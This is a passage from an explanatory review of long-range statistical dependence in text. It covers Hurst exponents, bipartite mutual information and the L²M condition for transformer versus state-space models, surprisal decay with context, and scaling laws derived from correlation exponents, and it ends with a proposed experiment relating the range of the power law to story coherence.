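An exponent based on meaning is thus a better candidate for measuring sustained topic, but it wouldn't detect other aspects of coherence. Shuffling the words within each block of 500 would destroy every sentence but leave the correlations at lags of several thousand words almost unchanged. The measure also depends on genre. Relative to shuffled text, the gaps were 33% more uneven in the eight non-fiction books and 23% more uneven in the novels. This is probably because non-fiction gives each chapter its own subject, and doesn't mean that novels are less coherent.

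Sentence lengths can also be strongly correlated in nonsense. In *Fractal Illusions*, Zeng, Cui and Li (2025) removed all punctuation from the Chinese novel *Fan Hua* and asked 20 students to insert new punctuation at random, each in a different section. The resulting sentence lengths had a Hurst exponent of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the original novel. When the researchers scrambled the characters first, the exponent was 0.82, or 0.89 if commas, colons and semicolons also counted as boundaries. In another experiment, 150 students each picked one sentence from each of forty books, and the combined text had an exponent of 0.83. Shuffling the sentences by computer reduced all these values to about 0.5.

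Zeng and colleagues conclude that correlations in sentence length are not a fundamental feature of human writing. Differences between the students may explain much of the result. One student might insert a full stop every ten characters and another every fifty. A text assembled section by section would then jump from one average sentence length to another, which raises H. Shuffling the sentences only within each student's contribution would show whether this is the cause.

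Correlations in sentence length don't seem to be necessary for coherence either. Zeng and colleagues report that one of them wrote a text to fit a computer-shuffled sequence of sentence lengths, and that such a text can still be natural and coherent. The exercise was informal, but the result is plausible because a writer can usually split a long sentence without changing its meaning.

Finally, more correlation isn't always better, since repetition can raise H while making a text worse, as in *A Tale of Two Structures*.

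### What pairs of words leave out

All these exponents describe pairs of positions, but much of the dependence in a text may involve more than two. For example, a sequence could start with 1,000 coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, followed by 999 digits that are each 0 if two neighbouring tosses were the same and 1 if they differed. Any two digits in the whole sequence are independent, so the two-point mutual information is zero at every lag, even though the tosses completely determine the 999 later digits.

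Similarly, in a detective story, the facts that a train was late and that the butler travelled by train may each reveal nothing alone, but together they can destroy his alibi.

Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, therefore measure the dependence between whole passages. If X is the first half of a text and Y the second, the bipartite mutual information is

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

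where H here stands for entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a passage, and not for the Hurst exponent. In the coin example, the tosses and the later digits share 999 bits.

Two-point mutual information can also exaggerate memory. Chen and colleagues give the example of a text that repeats one randomly chosen token throughout. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the mutual information between any two positions is 16.6 bits, however far apart they are. The mutual information between the two halves of the text is also 16.6 bits, however long the text is. Copying the previous token is enough to continue the text, even though the constant two-point value suggests an extremely long memory.

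For real text, Chen and colleagues report that the information shared by the two halves grows as a power of the total length L:

I(X; Y) ∝ L^κ, with κ between 0 and 1.

(They write β for κ.) To estimate it, they used Llama 3.1 405B to score the second half of a passage with and without the first half, and averaged the difference in log-probability. They also compared the score of the true second half with the score of a second half from another passage. Both methods gave a power law over thousands of tokens, in books published before 1919 and in Wikipedia. The estimates leave out any information that the model fails to detect, and Chen and colleagues think that their exponents are probably too low.

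Earlier estimates of κ differ widely. Hilberg, who first proposed a law of this kind, estimated about 0.5 from passages of up to 100 characters. A later study used compression programs on texts of up to millions of tokens and obtained about 0.95. Chen and colleagues consider that estimate too high because compression is imperfect. When a text becomes 100 times as long, the information shared between its halves grows 10-fold if κ is 0.5 and 79-fold if κ is 0.95.

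The binary tree that gave a power law for pairs of symbols can't produce this growth. Wherever its bottom row is split, the two sides depend on each other only through symbols that have descendants on both sides, and each level of the tree has at most one such symbol. A row of about a million binary symbols comes from 20 rounds of copying, so its two parts share at most 20 bits, and doubling the row adds at most one more.

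According to Chen and colleagues, the bipartite mutual information of one-dimensional critical systems also grows only as the logarithm of length. They therefore call it misleading to infer from power-law correlations that language resembles a critical system. Correlations between pairs may decay the same way in both, even if the two differ greatly in how much one half of a text or system reveals about the other half.

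Bipartite mutual information measures how much a writer or model would have to keep track of, but it doesn't measure coherence, because it doesn't separate plot and facts from verbatim repetition. If the second half of a text copies the first word for word, the halves share all the information they contain, but the result isn't a good novel.

### How much a model has to store

To reproduce this dependence, a model has to carry information from the first half of a text into the second. Chen and colleagues call everything it carries forward, apart from the current token, the history state z. They prove that

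I(X; Y) ≤ C · dim(z) + log M,

where dim(z) is the number of values in the state, C is a constant that limits how much information each value can hold, and M is the size of the vocabulary. The proof is short. Everything the model knows about the first half reaches the second through the state and the current token, and neither can pass on more information than it contains.

Since the left-hand side grows as L^κ, the size of the state must grow at least that fast. This is the L²M condition, short for "long-context language modelling". It has different consequences for different architectures:

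| Architecture | What it stores | Growth with text length | Meets the condition at a fixed model size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Two vectors per layer for every earlier token, called keys and values | Proportional to L | Yes |
| Recurrent networks, state-space models such as Mamba, linear attention | A state of fixed size | None | No, not for arbitrarily long texts |

The transformer's memory requires computation that grows as the square of the text's length. A fixed-state model needs less computation on long texts, but according to the theorem it must eventually get bigger to capture all the dependence.

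Chen and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial number sequences in which the bipartite mutual information grows as a power law. GPT-2's errors stayed about the same as the sequences got longer. Smaller Mamba models got worse, and only much larger ones did about as well as GPT-2 at 4,096 positions. On books, a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million predicted early tokens about equally well, but GPT-2 predicted later tokens better. A GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters predicted early tokens worse than a Mamba model with 790 million, but predicted later tokens about as well.

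These results agree with the condition, but the theorem alone probably doesn't explain the results for the books. Half of a 4,096-token passage has roughly 10,000 characters. At about one bit per character, a high estimate for English, it contains about 10,000 bits, so the two halves can't share more than that. A state with 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each could hold 160,000 bits. The fixed-state models more likely did worse because they have to select what to store from the earlier text before processing the later text that depends on it, and they may do this inefficiently.

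For the same reason, meeting the condition doesn't show that a transformer will write coherently. A transformer may have a character's eye colour in its stored keys and values and still fail to retrieve it. Chen and colleagues call the condition necessary but not sufficient, and add that a larger Mamba model can still take less compute in practice than a smaller transformer.

### How prediction improves with context

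Surprisal indicates more directly whether models use distant text. Scheibner and colleagues measured the average surprisal of the next token after contexts of different lengths. On web pages, it kept falling up to about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens, with no sign of levelling off. It also kept falling on Wikipedia. In poetry it seemed to level off, perhaps because a long stretch of a poetry collection contains several separate poems.

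Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, so the decline is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. If the next character depended directly only on the previous 1,000, a longer context wouldn't help a perfect predictor. The continued improvement therefore points to dependence over longer distances, either direct or through a shared latent variable.

As the context grows, the models predict a growing share of tokens with near certainty. This accounts for about half of the fall in their average uncertainty, and a small general decrease accounts for the rest. The nearly certain tokens could be names and facts from earlier in the text, which would matter for coherence, or stock phrases that a web page repeats. Sorting the tokens by type would help distinguish these possibilities.

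The fall in surprisal and the growth in bipartite mutual information are closely related. Suppose the average surprisal after N tokens approaches its limit h as N^(−δ). Adding up the surprisals gives the entropy of a text of length L:

H(L) ≈ hL + A · L^(1−δ), where A is a constant.

If both halves have the same statistics, the information they share is

2H(L/2) − H(L) ≈ A(2^δ − 1) · L^(1−δ).

The terms with h cancel, so κ = 1 − δ. If surprisal falls as one over the square root of the context length, as Hilberg thought, κ is 0.5. A slower fall gives a larger κ, because distant text remains useful for longer.

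### From correlations to scaling laws

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, combine δ with the decay exponent γ to predict how much a model gains from more training data. Their argument has three steps:

1. In a training set of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is proportional to P^(−1/2). The true correlation at lag n is proportional to n^(−γ), so it stands out from the noise only up to a lag n* that grows as P^(1/(2γ)).
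2. The model can use context only up to about n* tokens. It learns to use the context within this distance relatively fast, so most of the remaining avoidable error comes from the text beyond n*.
3. The avoidable error is then proportional to n*^(−δ), and therefore to P^(−α), with

α = δ / (2γ).

(The paper uses γ for δ and β for γ.) They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

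| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation exponent γ | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Surprisal exponent δ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Predicted α | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Avoidable error left after a tenfold increase in data | 65% | 72% |

For TinyStories, for example, α is 0.325 / (2 × 0.88) = 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues trained models from scratch on different amounts of data, using GPT-2-style models for both collections and Llama-style models for TinyStories. The error fell at close to the predicted rate, even though they fitted no parameter to the learning curves. The surprisal exponent, however, comes from trained models, because counting words directly is impossible for long contexts.

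The theory also predicts that models learn to use distant context last. Doubling n* takes 3.4 times as much data for TinyStories and 3.7 times for WikiText. This fits what Scheibner and colleagues observed. Their model came close to its final performance on short contexts early in training but improved much more slowly on long ones.

The evidence covers only short distances, however. In the largest experiments, n* was a few tens of tokens, or at most a few sentences. At WikiText's rate, increasing n* a thousandfold would take about 440,000 times as much data, but this extrapolation is unreliable because the correlations in WikiText decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens.

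A model may not need to learn each distance separately, either. The same rule for working out who "she" refers to can apply whether the name came 20 or 2,000 tokens earlier. Cagnetta and colleagues acknowledge that networks can sometimes beat the limit in their theory. In simple artificial grammars, convolutional networks learn from less data than the theory suggests because they use the same pattern detector at every position.

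This formula is probably the most successful practical use of a correlation exponent in the study of language models. But it predicts average error, which is a poor guide to coherence. Suppose a model gives a character's correct name a probability of 50% where a careful reader would give it 99%. This adds about one bit of error at that token, or only 0.001 bits per token averaged over a 1,000-token passage, but if the model then writes the wrong name, the story contradicts itself.

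### Whether the range of the power law limits a text's length

Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov suggested in 2023 that how correlations decay in a model's text might limit the length of text the model is suitable for. A stronger version of this idea is that a model can write naturally only up to the lag at which these correlations stop following a power law. For the small models that Mikhaylovskiy tested later, this limit would be about 2,000 words.

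The range of correlations in a text can be at most an upper limit on how far the text stays coherent. If a model's text loses all correlation after 2,000 words, it has probably lost its topic too, but a surrogate can follow a power law over the length of a whole book without containing one natural sentence. Even an upper limit is doubtful, because some novels have short correlations by design. According to Zeng and colleagues, Dec and colleagues (2024) found no significant correlations in sentence length beyond the scale of an average chapter in Julio Cortázar's *Hopscotch*, whose chapters can be read in more than one order. The range could also depend on what is measured, since correlations between topics might extend further than those between sentence lengths.

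The range of correlations is hard to measure because the apparent range depends on the length of the text, even when the underlying power law never ends. In *Great Expectations*, which has about 63,000 words after filtering, Degli Esposti and Montemurro could distinguish an autocorrelation from zero only if it exceeded 0.008. A correlation of 0.1 · τ^(−0.5) falls below that threshold at a lag τ of about 160. In a book four times as long, the threshold would be half as high, and the same correlation would be detectable up to a lag of about 650.

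A proper test would need a separate measurement of coherence and texts far longer than the 400-token ones in *A Tale of Two Structures*. The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Several models each write a few hundred stories of 100,000 words from the same prompts.
2. Researchers average the correlations over each model's stories, using the same encoding and the same amount of text, and estimate where each power law ends.
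3. Readers who don't know the results mark the first contradiction, lost reference or forgotten plot line in each story.
4. The researchers then shorten the models' context windows, which should shorten the correlations, and repeat both measurements.

If the proposal is right, the first serious failures should appear near the distance where the power law ends, and both should move when the context window shrinks. The power law's range should also predict the failures better than simpler quantities such as model size or the amount of repetition. Many stories that stay consistent far beyond that distance would count against the proposal. Contradictions well before it would too, if the range is supposed to predict when a text breaks down and not just set an upper limit.
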